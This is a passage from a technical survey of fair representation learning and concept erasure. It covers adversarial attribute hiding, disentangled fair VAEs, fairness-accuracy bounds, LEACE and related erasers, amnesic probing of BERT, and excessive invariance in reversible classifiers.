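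Madras and colleagues tested whether this protection carries over to new tasks. They trained an encoder on the health records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute, and then predicted ten kinds of insurance claim that the encoder had not been trained on. They left out the classifier but kept the decoder, because without a reconstruction term the adversary would make the encoder discard everything irrelevant to the original task.

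Their fairness criterion here was *equalised odds*, which requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The unfairness score is the sum of the differences between the groups in these two rates. On average, it was about 20% lower than for a network trained directly on the raw data, and on seven of the ten tasks it was the lowest of the five methods compared. The reduction varied by task, from 0.419 to 0.199 on one but only from 0.510 to 0.439 on another.

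They also trained a separate network to predict the age group from the codes. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for codes made without fairness training. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time. By that measure, the method removed a little over half of the usable information about age.

### A separate dimension for each sensitive attribute

An owner who trains an encoder to hide sex and later needs to hide age has to retrain it. The Flexibly Fair VAE of Creager and colleagues uses disentanglement to let users choose after training which attributes to hide. If each sensitive attribute has its own dimension and the rest of the code contains no trace of it, deleting that dimension hides the attribute. Locatello and colleagues had shown that disentanglement needs more than unlabelled images, and in fairness problems the sensitive attributes can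 serve as labels.

The code has a general part z and one number bⱼ for each sensitive attribute sⱼ. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z,b) + \alpha \log p(s|b)\big] - \gamma D_{KL}\Big(q(z,b)\,\Big\|\,q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big) - D_{KL}\big(q(z,b|x)\,\|\,p(z,b)\big)$$

The reconstruction term and the last penalty come from the ordinary VAE. The α term, for *predictiveness*, is high when bⱼ alone predicts sⱼ. This fixes in advance which dimension encodes each attribute. The γ term, for *disentanglement*, penalises any dependence between z and the sensitive dimensions or among the sensitive dimensions.

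To estimate that dependence, Creager and colleagues shuffle each part of the codes separately across a batch of people, so a shuffled code might combine one person's age number with another's glasses number. Shuffling leaves the spread of each number unchanged but breaks any link between them. They then train an adversary to distinguish the real codes from the shuffled ones. If older people wear glasses more often, and the two numbers reflect this, high values occur together more often in the real codes, so the adversary can tell them apart. If even a strong adversary does no better than chance, the parts are independent.

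After training, a user who wants to hide sex and age deletes the dimensions for both or replaces them with random noise. The same code can protect a combination such as women over 60. Training requires labels for the sensitive attributes, but encoding a new person doesn't, which is useful where law or practice makes such information hard to collect. Each attribute needs only one dimension here because the user only wants to remove it, whereas the Conditional Subspace VAE uses two so that users can vary the attribute's style.

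The first test used DSpritesUnfair, a set of images of simple white shapes that Creager and colleagues sampled so that shape and horizontal position were correlated. They treated shape and size as sensitive, deleted the shape dimension, and trained a new classifier to predict position. The gap in predictions between shapes almost disappeared, with very little loss of accuracy. None of the comparison methods reduced the gap by more than about 0.05. These included β-VAE and FactorVAE, which penalise dependence but use no labels, and a version of the new model with labels but no independence penalty (γ = 0). The label term and the independence penalty therefore both seem necessary. Raising α also made shape harder for a probe to recover from the rest of the code, probably because storing shape in its own dimension makes it redundant elsewhere.

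The task was harder with real data. Communities and Crime contains statistics on 1,994 neighbourhoods, and the model had to predict violent crime while hiding the percentage of Black residents, their average income and the percentage of residents who speak little English. It was generally more accurate than the alternatives, but it didn't have the best trade-off for every combination of attributes. The three attributes are correlated, so the dimensions that represent them can't all be fully accurate and also independent of each other.

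In the test on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, the sensitive labels were "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male", and the task was to predict heavy makeup. Neither the Flexibly Fair VAE nor β-VAE was consistently better. The Flexibly Fair VAE was more accurate at every level of unfairness when the protected subgroup was men without glasses, but no setting achieved low unfairness when the subgroup was people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses.

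In the CelebA experiment, classifiers trained on the mean code were more accurate but much less fair than those trained on codes sampled with noise. This suggests that the attribute was hidden partly by the noise. If so, a vendor who obtained many samples for the same person could average them and recover some of the information the data owner wanted to hide.

### A limit that the user sets

In all of these methods, the designer controls hiding through a weight such as A_z or γ. A weight of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of unfairness, so the designer has to train many models and measure each one. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, let the user state a limit ε instead:

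$$\max\; I(X;Z|S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(Z;S) < \epsilon$$

Training should maximise the information that the code Z gives about a person beyond what the sensitive attribute S already gives. It does this by minimising the reconstruction error plus λ(C − ε), where C is an estimate of I(Z;S), the information that the code gives about the attribute, and ε is the limit on C. While C is above ε, training also raises λ, which puts more weight on hiding the attribute until the code meets the limit. Song and colleagues show that several earlier methods, including the prototypes and the adversary of Madras and colleagues, approximately optimise the same objective with λ fixed.

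Adjusting λ during training saved a lot of computation, because one run per limit gave more informative codes than a search over 25 runs with fixed weights. With a limit of 0.10 on the Adult data, the estimated information on test data was between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on how often the adversary was updated. With a limit of 0.30 on the health data, it was between 0.17 and 0.28. The health experiment covered 18 groups (nine age ranges for each of two sexes), too many for earlier methods that compare two groups.

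The estimate C determines how firm the limit is. One option is the VAE's penalty, which is always at least as large as I(Z;S). But it also restricts all other information in the code, so a strict limit makes the code less useful. The other option uses an adversary and restricts harmless information less, but it is an upper bound only if the adversary is optimal.

A small limit can also permit more discrimination than it seems to. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* proves that mutual information between the code and the attribute bounds the demographic parity gap of any decision rule. But with two groups of equal size, a vendor can accept 72% of one and 28% of the other when the mutual information is only about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). A user who cares about acceptance rates should therefore calculate the gap that ε allows before choosing it.

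### What a new attacker can recover

The guarantee from Madras and colleagues also depends on an optimal adversary, and nobody can be sure they have trained one. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) measured how much this matters. Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on two tasks, predicting whether a tweet's mood was positive and whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the tweeter's race, gender or age from the network's representation. They balanced the data so that the task label gave no clue to the hidden attribute and guessing would be right half the time.

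For mood and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, which by the usual standard meant that race had been removed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In the other combinations, the attacker also did better than the training adversary, whose accuracy was always near 50%.

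| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The first column shows that a network can encode race even when race doesn't help with its task. The second shows that adversarial training removes some of this information, though it removed very little for gender and age. On balanced data, 56% accuracy corresponds to a score of 0.12 on the measure used by Madras and colleagues, so a vendor could use this attacker to create a 12-point gap in acceptance rates. Another model assigned the race labels using the writers' locations and words, which makes language an unusually strong clue to race in this data. The gender and age labels came from people's profiles, so that caveat doesn't apply to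 them.

Stronger adversaries helped inconsistently. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for mood and race, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. A larger adversary helped hide gender but not race. Overfitting doesn't explain the leak, because attackers could still recover the attribute from the tweets the encoder was trained on.

An adversary's failure is weak evidence that an attribute is hidden, because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. For example, an encoder could store race as the sign of one number and reverse the sign each time the adversary has learned it. The adversary would keep using an outdated rule and average about 50% accuracy, although the number would determine race perfectly at every moment. Once the encoder is frozen, a new probe can learn the current rule. Elazar and Goldberg found the gap surprising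 and didn't establish its cause, so this is only one possible explanation. They traced most of the leak to the part of the network that combines words. A smaller part came from the word representations themselves, possibly because rare words received too few updates to lose their association with one group.

Even the new attacker's accuracy is only a lower bound on the leak, since a stronger attacker might extract more. Closed-form erasure calculates the edit directly instead of training against an attacker, but its guarantee covers a narrower class of probes.

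### The cost of equal acceptance rates

Even perfect hiding has a cost when the groups differ in the outcome to predict. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members with the positive outcome, such as repaying a loan. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, then

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1|$$

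where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates in the two groups and p₀ and p₁ are their base rates.

The proof is short. If 60% of a group would repay and the lender accepts 45%, at least 15% of the group must be mistakes, however well the lender chooses. So a group's error rate is at least the difference between its acceptance rate and its base rate. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 and one acceptance rate for both groups, the smallest possible errors are:

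| Shared acceptance rate | Error, base rate 0.6 | Error, base rate 0.3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 70% |

The sum never falls below 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. At a 45% acceptance rate with 1,000 people in each group, the lender refuses 150 people who would have repaid and accepts 150 who won't. No encoder can avoid this, because the bound depends only on the final decisions. High overall accuracy can hide these errors, though. If the group with the lower base rate is a tenth of the population and the lender accepts 60% of both groups, the overall error rate is only 3%, but all the errors are in the minority group.

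If the acceptance rates may differ by some amount, the minimum sum of the two errors falls by that amount. In the example, allowing a difference of 0.1 lowers the minimum to 0.2.

The bound is less restrictive when the predictor already makes many errors. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned more than $50,000, so under exact parity the error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 0.197. Without an adversary, the network's error rates already summed to 0.275, and the gap in positive prediction rates between men and women was 0.189. A moderately weighted adversary cut the gap to 0.032, while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. With ten times that weight, the gap fell only slightly further, to 0.028, but the overall error rose to 20.1%.

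They also proved that hiding the group can bring the two groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both. On the Adult data, the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 without the adversary to 0.106 with the moderate one.

The bound counts every disagreement with the recorded outcomes as an error, so how much it matters depends on how far those outcomes can be trusted. If they reflect past discrimination, disagreeing with some of them may be intended, but if they are trustworthy, equal acceptance rates can be the wrong goal. Zemel and colleagues point out that demographic parity doesn't even rule out obvious abuse, since an employer could interview equal shares of both groups while deliberately choosing unqualified members of one.

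Equalised odds permits a perfect predictor, because such a predictor makes no errors in either group. But a representation trained to satisfy equalised odds hides less about the group. With groups of equal size and the base rates above, someone predicted to repay is twice as likely to belong to the first group as to the second, which is unacceptable to a data owner who wants to keep the group secret.

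### Hiding for fairness and hiding for privacy

For fairness, the owner needs decisions that treat groups alike. Two papers address weaknesses in the available guarantees. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) aims to let the user set a limit on unfairness that holds with a stated probability, despite chance variation in a finite data set. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with attributes such as age that don't divide naturally into two groups. Madras and colleagues had to split age at 70, which puts patients aged 71 and 95 in the same group.

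A fair representation may do nothing to protect privacy, which concerns what others can learn about an individual. The 2013 objective keeps as much information as possible about each person except group membership, so a code could hide someone's sex and still contain enough detail to identify them.

The best-known formal standard is *differential privacy*. Take two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A randomised analysis M satisfies the standard with parameter ε if, for every set of possible results O,

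$$P(M(D) \in O) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(D') \in O)$$

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. Zemel and colleagues compare differential privacy with fairness using a table that has a row for each person and a column for each attribute. Privacy limits the influence of a row, while fairness limits that of a column. Neither guarantees the other. A differentially private study could report that older people wear glasses more often, and a vendor could use that finding to guess who wears them.

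Average measures are too weak for privacy, even when the aim is to hide a single attribute. Suppose half of all people have a medical condition, and a code reveals with certainty whether one person in a hundred has it but gives no clue about anyone else. The mutual information is 0.01 bits, and no vendor can create a gap of more than one percentage point between people with the condition and people without it. A regulator concerned with fairness might accept that, but in a database of a million people, the code has disclosed whether 10,000 of them have the condition.

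## Can information be removed from a network that is already trained?

During training, the encoders in the advertising example learned to hide an attribute. The data owner often doesn't have that option because the representation comes from a finished model such as BERT. Such a model has no weights reserved for one attribute, so the owner can't remove the attribute simply by deleting weights. The owner can instead edit the vectors that the model produces. *Concept erasure* edits them so that a stated class of probes can no longer predict a concept, such as the attribute to be hidden.

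Most methods aim to stop linear probes from recovering the information. A linear probe makes its prediction using only a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation plus a constant, w·h + b. The last layer of many classifiers computes the same kind of sum.

### Projecting out one probe after another

The best-known early method is *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It repeats three steps:

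1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept. Its weights w, scaled to length 1, form a direction.
2. Project this direction out of every representation, h − (h·w)w, so that the probe now gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the result. Stop if it does no better than always guessing the most common answer, and otherwise go back to step 2.

One round is rarely enough because several directions contain information about the concept. In the three-number face, projecting out the glasses axis left age as a clue to whether the person wears glasses. INLP would remove that clue in the next round.

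INLP can also remove more than it needs to. In that example, projecting out the single direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) was enough to make the averages for wearers and non-wearers equal. But training a probe tends to produce a direction in which the groups overlap little. If age varies widely within each group, that direction depends mostly on the glasses number, and the averages still differ after it is projected out. The next round then removes the other direction in the glasses-age plane, which erases both numbers.

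The excess can be large. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes to erase gender from BERT's 768-number vectors for short biographies. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out a single direction, the difference between the averages. On word vectors, this blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. INLP scored better on one test of gender stereotypes.

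Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a collection of word vectors. Before the edit, a linear probe could tell words associated with men from words associated with women every time. After 35 rounds of INLP, the probe's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. On the biographies, INLP cut a classifier's accuracy at predicting a person's profession from 80.9% to 75.2%. It also reduced a measure of bias, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognises members of a profession, from 0.184 to 0.095.

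### The equal-means condition

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that an edit prevents every linear probe from beating the best constant guess if and only if it gives every class the same mean representation. A constant guess assigns the same probabilities to every example. A probe beats it by achieving a lower average loss under at least one loss function that is convex in the probe's output, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise.

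If all classes have the same mean representation and the loss is convex, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. Because the probe is linear, the average score of a class equals the score of its mean. With a convex loss, the average loss for scores of 1 and 3 is at least the loss for their average, 2. Replacing every member of a class with the class mean therefore can't increase the average loss. When the class means are all equal, this replacement gives every example the same score, which is equivalent to a constant guess.

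Conversely, if the class means differ, a probe can beat the best constant guess. Starting from that guess, a small change in the weights changes the cross-entropy in proportion to the difference between the class means in the direction of the change, so some small change lowers the loss.

### The smallest edit that makes the means equal

Many edits satisfy this condition, including replacing every vector by zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representation least:

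$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x-\mu)$$

The edit subtracts the overall mean μ and then applies W, which *whitens* the data, meaning that it rescales and mixes the dimensions until they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. P keeps only the part that lies along the directions in which the whitened class means differ. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the edit subtracts the result from x. For a concept with two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, this removes at most one whitened direction. If Δ is the difference between the two means and the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the formula becomes

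$$r(x) = x - \Delta\,\frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$$

Each person thus loses some multiple of Δ, and the whitening determines how large a multiple.

For the glasses and age numbers, Δ = (4, 3). Suppose that within each group the two numbers are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 for glasses and 3 for age. Let g and a be a person's deviations from the overall means. Ordinary projection subtracts Δ times (4g + 3a)/25, while LEACE subtracts Δ times (4g + a/3)/17. LEACE gives age little weight because most of the variation in age is unrelated to glasses.

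For someone with an average glasses number and an age number 3 above average, projection subtracts (1.44, 1.08) from the code, while LEACE subtracts only (0.24, 0.18). When the groups are the same size, the average squared change is 10.1 for projection and 7.7 for LEACE, and both methods make the group means equal.

Belrose and colleagues prove that no affine edit (a linear map plus a shift) equalises the means with a smaller average squared change than LEACE. This holds for every way of weighting the dimensions that comes from an inner product. But the guarantee covers only the average change, so some people's codes may move further than under another edit. LEACE also doesn't account for which changes would hurt a later task. A later method, SPLINCE, addresses this by preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label.

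Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for the same kind of biographies. The accuracy of linear probes for gender fell to chance. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the bias measure fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the bias measure to 0.158. A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the means for men and women overall but not within each profession, so a refitted classifier can still use gender differences among nurses, for example. Ravfogel and colleagues had foreseen this problem, so they trained each INLP probe on the members of one randomly chosen profession.

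### Equal means and a curved boundary

Suppose a representation consists of one number. Half of class A is at −1 and half at +1, all of class B is at 0, and the classes are equally large. Both classes have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes nothing. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns a weight of zero and assigns every example a probability of 0.5 for each class. But the rule x² > 0.5 separates the classes perfectly.

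Even a linear threshold recovers some information about the class here. A vendor who accepts everyone above 0.5 accepts half of class A and nobody from class B, so guessing A for everyone accepted and B for everyone rejected is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns average loss rather than accuracy.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly argues that equal class means don't guarantee a chance-level AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. If a third of class A sits at −2 and the rest at +1, its mean is still 0, but x ranks a member of A above a member of B two-thirds of the time. A data owner who has to limit the gap in acceptance rates therefore can't rely on equal means.

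### Erasure against nonlinear probes

To defeat every possible probe, the edited representation Z must satisfy I(Z;S) = 0, where S is the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much of the original representation X can survive:

$$I(Z;X) \le H(X|S)$$

The bound is the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely codes, four for people with glasses and four for people without. A code carries 3 bits, one of which records whether the person wears glasses, so at most 2 bits can remain after that bit is removed. An edit reaches this limit by pairing each wearer's code with a non-wearer's and mapping both to the same output.

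Such a neat pairing isn't always possible, for example when the codes in one group are more evenly spread than in the other. The analysis also assumes that the set of codes is finite and that no code occurs in both groups, and the pairing requires knowing how often each code occurs. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information is intractable unless someone knows in detail how the data arise. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

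Practical methods aim only to remove every dependence they can detect. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between f(Z) and g(S), taken over the pairs of smooth functions f of the representation Z and g of the concept S that vary together most. In the example with −1, 0 and +1, a function shaped like x² reveals the class. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if Z and S are independent.

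Their method, Obliviator, works in rounds. In round i, it trains an encoder to minimise

$$\text{HSIC}(Z,S)-\tau_x\,\text{HSIC}(Z,X)-\tau_i\,\text{HSIC}(Z,X^{i})-\tau_y\,\text{HSIC}(Z,Y)$$

where X is the original representation, Xⁱ the input to this round, Y the task label, and each τ a weight. The first term removes the concept, and the others preserve useful information. If no task labels are available, the method omits the last term. Before the next round, it looks for functions of Z that vary with X, Xⁱ and Y but have no covariance with S, and uses their values as the new input. Earlier kernel methods mapped the representation into a space of curved functions and did linear erasure there, which left them open to probes that are nonlinear in that space.

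Akbari and colleagues tested their method, Obliviator, by trying to erase race from vectors representing tweets and gender from vectors representing biographies. They used several nonlinear probes to predict the erased concept and reported the accuracy of the best one. On vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned for each task, that probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than guessing after the best earlier method, and close to guessing after Obliviator.

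With task labels, Obliviator erased race from the tweets with very little loss of accuracy in predicting mood or mentions. The loss was larger without those labels, and it also grew when race and mood were more strongly correlated in the data. For biographies, the loss was smaller with vectors from Llama and DeepSeek models than with BERT's, and it was mild with DeepSeek vectors and task labels.

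Akbari and colleagues take the DeepSeek result as a strong sign that the loss of accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real link between gender and profession. This can be only part of the explanation, because men and women do differ in their professions. The reasoning behind Zhao and Gordon's bound therefore implies that erasing gender completely must cause some errors with any model.

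### Editing a map of concepts

LEACE and Obliviator each perform one fixed operation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) presents a method that lets a user describe the desired result on a map of concepts, called a Topological Concept Representation (TCR). The method then searches for an edit that produces that result.

Each concept on the map is a peak. Its height m is how much a probe on the representation improves on a constant guess. The height of the pass between two peaks depends on how much erasing one concept damages the other. To measure this damage, the method erases concept i with LEACE and calculates the fraction of concept j's height that disappears, then repeats this with i and j swapped. The pass height is the average of the two fractions multiplied by the height of the lower peak.

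Suppose glasses has a height of 0.6 and age has a height of 0.5. If erasing glasses lowers age to 0.3, age loses 40%. If erasing age lowers glasses to 0.48, glasses loses 20%. The height of the pass is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

When there are many concepts, the method keeps only the passes where separate groups of peaks first join as the level falls. To erase a concept, the user sets its peak to zero. To separate two concepts, the user lowers the pass between them. To transfer concepts from one model to another, the user takes the first model's map as the target for the second. An optimiser then adjusts either a transformation of the representation or the network itself until the resulting map is close to the target.

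Pont and Garth tested erasure on four data sets. One was Waterbirds, which contains pictures of land and water birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They measured the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst, and compared methods that left little of the concept readable by a linear probe.

| Data set | No edit | LEACE | Obliviator | TCR separation, then LEACE | TCR erasure |
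|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56.54% | 13.71% | 18.68% | 74.45% | 71.17% |
| Biographies | 78.77% | 59.47% | 58.18% | 81.61% | 86.52% |
| Tweets, mentions | 39.20% | 50.45% | 50.56% | 58.04% | 55.70% |
| Online comments | 53.29% | 52.59% | 52.56% | 60.58% | 57.37% |

On Waterbirds, LEACE alone scored only 13.71% on the worst group, perhaps because much of the information that identifies the background also identifies the bird. Separating the two concepts before applying LEACE avoided this. Separation requires task labels, which LEACE doesn't use, but labels alone don't explain the gain, since SPLINCE also uses them and scored the same as LEACE. The comparison doesn't show that nonlinear probes would fail to recover the background, because the limit on remaining information applied only to linear probes.

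For transfer, Pont and Garth trained small image classifiers to imitate a larger one. Matching the larger network's map raised one small network's accuracy to 73.68%, compared with 73.35% for the best existing method. It also made the larger network's concepts easier to read from the small one, where linear probes explained 60.05% of their variation instead of 54.51%. With another small network, an existing method did better on both measures.

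### Erasing from a layer and changing what a model does

A successful erasure shows only that certain probes can't read a concept from one layer's output. The model may never have used the concept, and later layers may still be able to recover it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared how well probes could read a property with how much the model used it. They took BERT's final representation of a word, removed a grammatical property with INLP, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured the change in accuracy.

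The study used two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to measure the damage that any edit of that size would do. The other restored the erased property as an extra input and retrained the last layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property accounts for the damage. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, which was easy because the words were in its input.

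| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 738 | 12.31% | 7.05% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.50% | 585 | 56.47% | 12.31% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.34% | 264 | 89.65% | 61.92% |
| Type of named entity | 93.53% | 133 | 92.56% | 83.14% |
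| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 93.75% | 94.21% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 22 | 93.86% | 94.32% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet removing this information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property hurt word prediction. We can conclude little from the result for grammatical relations, because INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions and removing random dimensions did nearly as much harm.

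Removing information about the 12 parts of speech from BERT lowered its accuracy at predicting hidden words from 56.98% to 33.28%, while removing information at random lowered it only to 54.55%. Some of the errors were consistent with the loss of part-of-speech information. For example, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had previously predicted "and", "of" and "a".

Erasure at an earlier layer was often temporary. Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, and new probes trained on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. A later layer can make curved information linear. In the example with −1, 0 and +1, it could compute the absolute value, which is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The edit also left BERT's special marker tokens unchanged, so some information may have passed through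 those.

The choice of eraser also affects the conclusions. Belrose and colleagues repeated the single-layer experiment with visible words and 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. An analyst using only INLP would have concluded that the model relies on grammar at earlier layers than it does.

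Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer to stop later layers from recovering an erased concept, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit the edit for the first layer, run the edited vectors through that layer, fit the next edit on the output, and repeat this through the remaining layers. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the error to 3.24, so much of the increase under that method came from damage to other information.

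Scrubbing a concept from a trained model may not give the same result as training without the concept. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from Pythia 12B raised its error from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting words by their frequency alone. A model trained without part-of-speech information should at least match that baseline, so part of the increase probably came from giving the scrubbed layers inputs unlike any in training. Belrose and colleagues suggest applying the edits during training so that the other weights can adapt, but they note that the model might then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

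## What does a classifier ignore, and can training change that?

Erasure removes information on purpose, but ordinary training also makes a classifier discard information, because the classifier has to reduce a whole picture to a few class scores. The discarded information may include what a person would use to name the picture. Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge studied this problem, which became the main subject of Zemel's April 2020 talk, *Learning Controllable Representations*.

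A classifier is *invariant* to a change in its input if its output stays the same. Some invariance is desirable, because a 3 is still a 3 after moving two pixels to the left. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call invariance excessive when it extends to changes that matter. Let D(x) be the class that the classifier gives to picture x, and o(x) the class that a person gives it. An attacker who turns x into x* can exploit two kinds of error:

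- *Too sensitive:* o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x). Faint noise changes the answer from "cat" to "dog" although a person still sees the cat.
- *Too invariant:* o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x). The picture now shows a dog and the answer is still "cat".

A highly accurate classifier can still be excessively invariant. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of classifying points by which of two high-dimensional spheres of different sizes they lie on. A classifier that computes the distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate gets every ordinary test point right, because one coordinate rarely contributes much. Yet an attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only that coordinate, without changing the classifier's answer.

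### Running a classifier backwards

In most networks, it is hard to find out what each layer discarded. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier from reversible blocks. The simplest such block splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + t(x_1)$$

where t is a small network. To reverse the block, one computes t(y₁) and subtracts it from y₂. If x = (2, 5) and t(2) = 3, the output is (2, 8), and 8 − 3 gives back the 5. The function t doesn't have to be reversible itself. Other blocks also multiply x₂ by a factor that depends on x₁.

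A stack of these blocks, F, turns a picture into a vector z with as many numbers as the picture. The classifier uses one number per class as the class scores, z_s, and does not use the rest, z_n. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this reversible classifier had an error rate of 29.50%. Two ordinary networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, had error rates of 30.43% and 24.70%, so the reversible classifier was about as accurate as ResNet18.

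The test takes the scores from picture A and everything else from picture B, and runs the network backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s^A,\, z_n^B)$$

On ImageNet, the result looks like picture B but has all 1,000 class scores of picture A. The same happened with handwritten digits. Replacing every class score fails to change the object in the picture, just as setting the glasses number to 0 in the three-number face example failed to remove the glasses.

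The combined pictures needn't resemble anything in the training data, because real photographs may never pair those scores with that z_n. Rounding errors can also prevent a reversible network from reversing. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On three other collections of natural images, the reconstruction error was infinite for 24.9% to 38.9% of images. Blocks that multiply were more prone to this than blocks that only add. A safe check is to run the combined picture forwards again and compare the scores.

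Jacobsen and colleagues also found the problem in an ordinary ResNet152, which can't run backwards. They adjusted one picture's pixels over 3,000 gradient steps until its 1,000 scores approximately matched those of a different picture, but its content still didn't match the scores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) presents a more recent method that doesn't need gradients. It searches for images as different as possible from a reference image while keeping the activity of one unit in a ResNet50 nearly constant.

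### The second copy

Since F is reversible, z contains all the information in x about the class y. This information divides into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s)$$

The last term is the class information that z_n adds to what the scores already provide. Cross-entropy training increases the first term. The total is fixed for given data, so the last term shrinks as the first grows. But even when the last term reaches zero, z_n can hold a complete copy of the class information.

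Suppose that ten digits are equally common and that each training picture also has a small mark that identifies its digit. The class label then has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If the scores depend only on the mark, I(y;z_s) is already at its maximum of 3.32 bits, and training with cross-entropy can't raise it further. The digit's shape can stay in z_n, where it affects how the picture looks but not the classifier's answer. The classifier then fails on pictures without the mark.

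Ordinary handwritten digits have no such mark, but Jacobsen and colleagues found a second copy there too. A new classifier trained only on z_n was wrong 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores.

To remove the copy, they use the same kind of adversary as the fairness methods. Their *independence cross-entropy* loss is

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y|z_s) + \log q_\phi(y|z_n)\big]$$

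The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the scores. In the second, a *nuisance classifier* q learns to predict the class from z_n, and the main network learns to make it fail. A reversible network can't delete information, so any class information removed from z_n has to be available from the scores. A further term encourages z_n to follow a simple distribution and to be independent of the scores.

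### What the theorem guarantees

Jacobsen and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the class scores keep all the available class information when the data change from D, the training data, to D′.

1. Training has succeeded completely, so I_D(y;z_n) = 0.
2. The change doesn't make z_n more informative about the class: I_D′(y;z_n) ≤ I_D(y;z_n).
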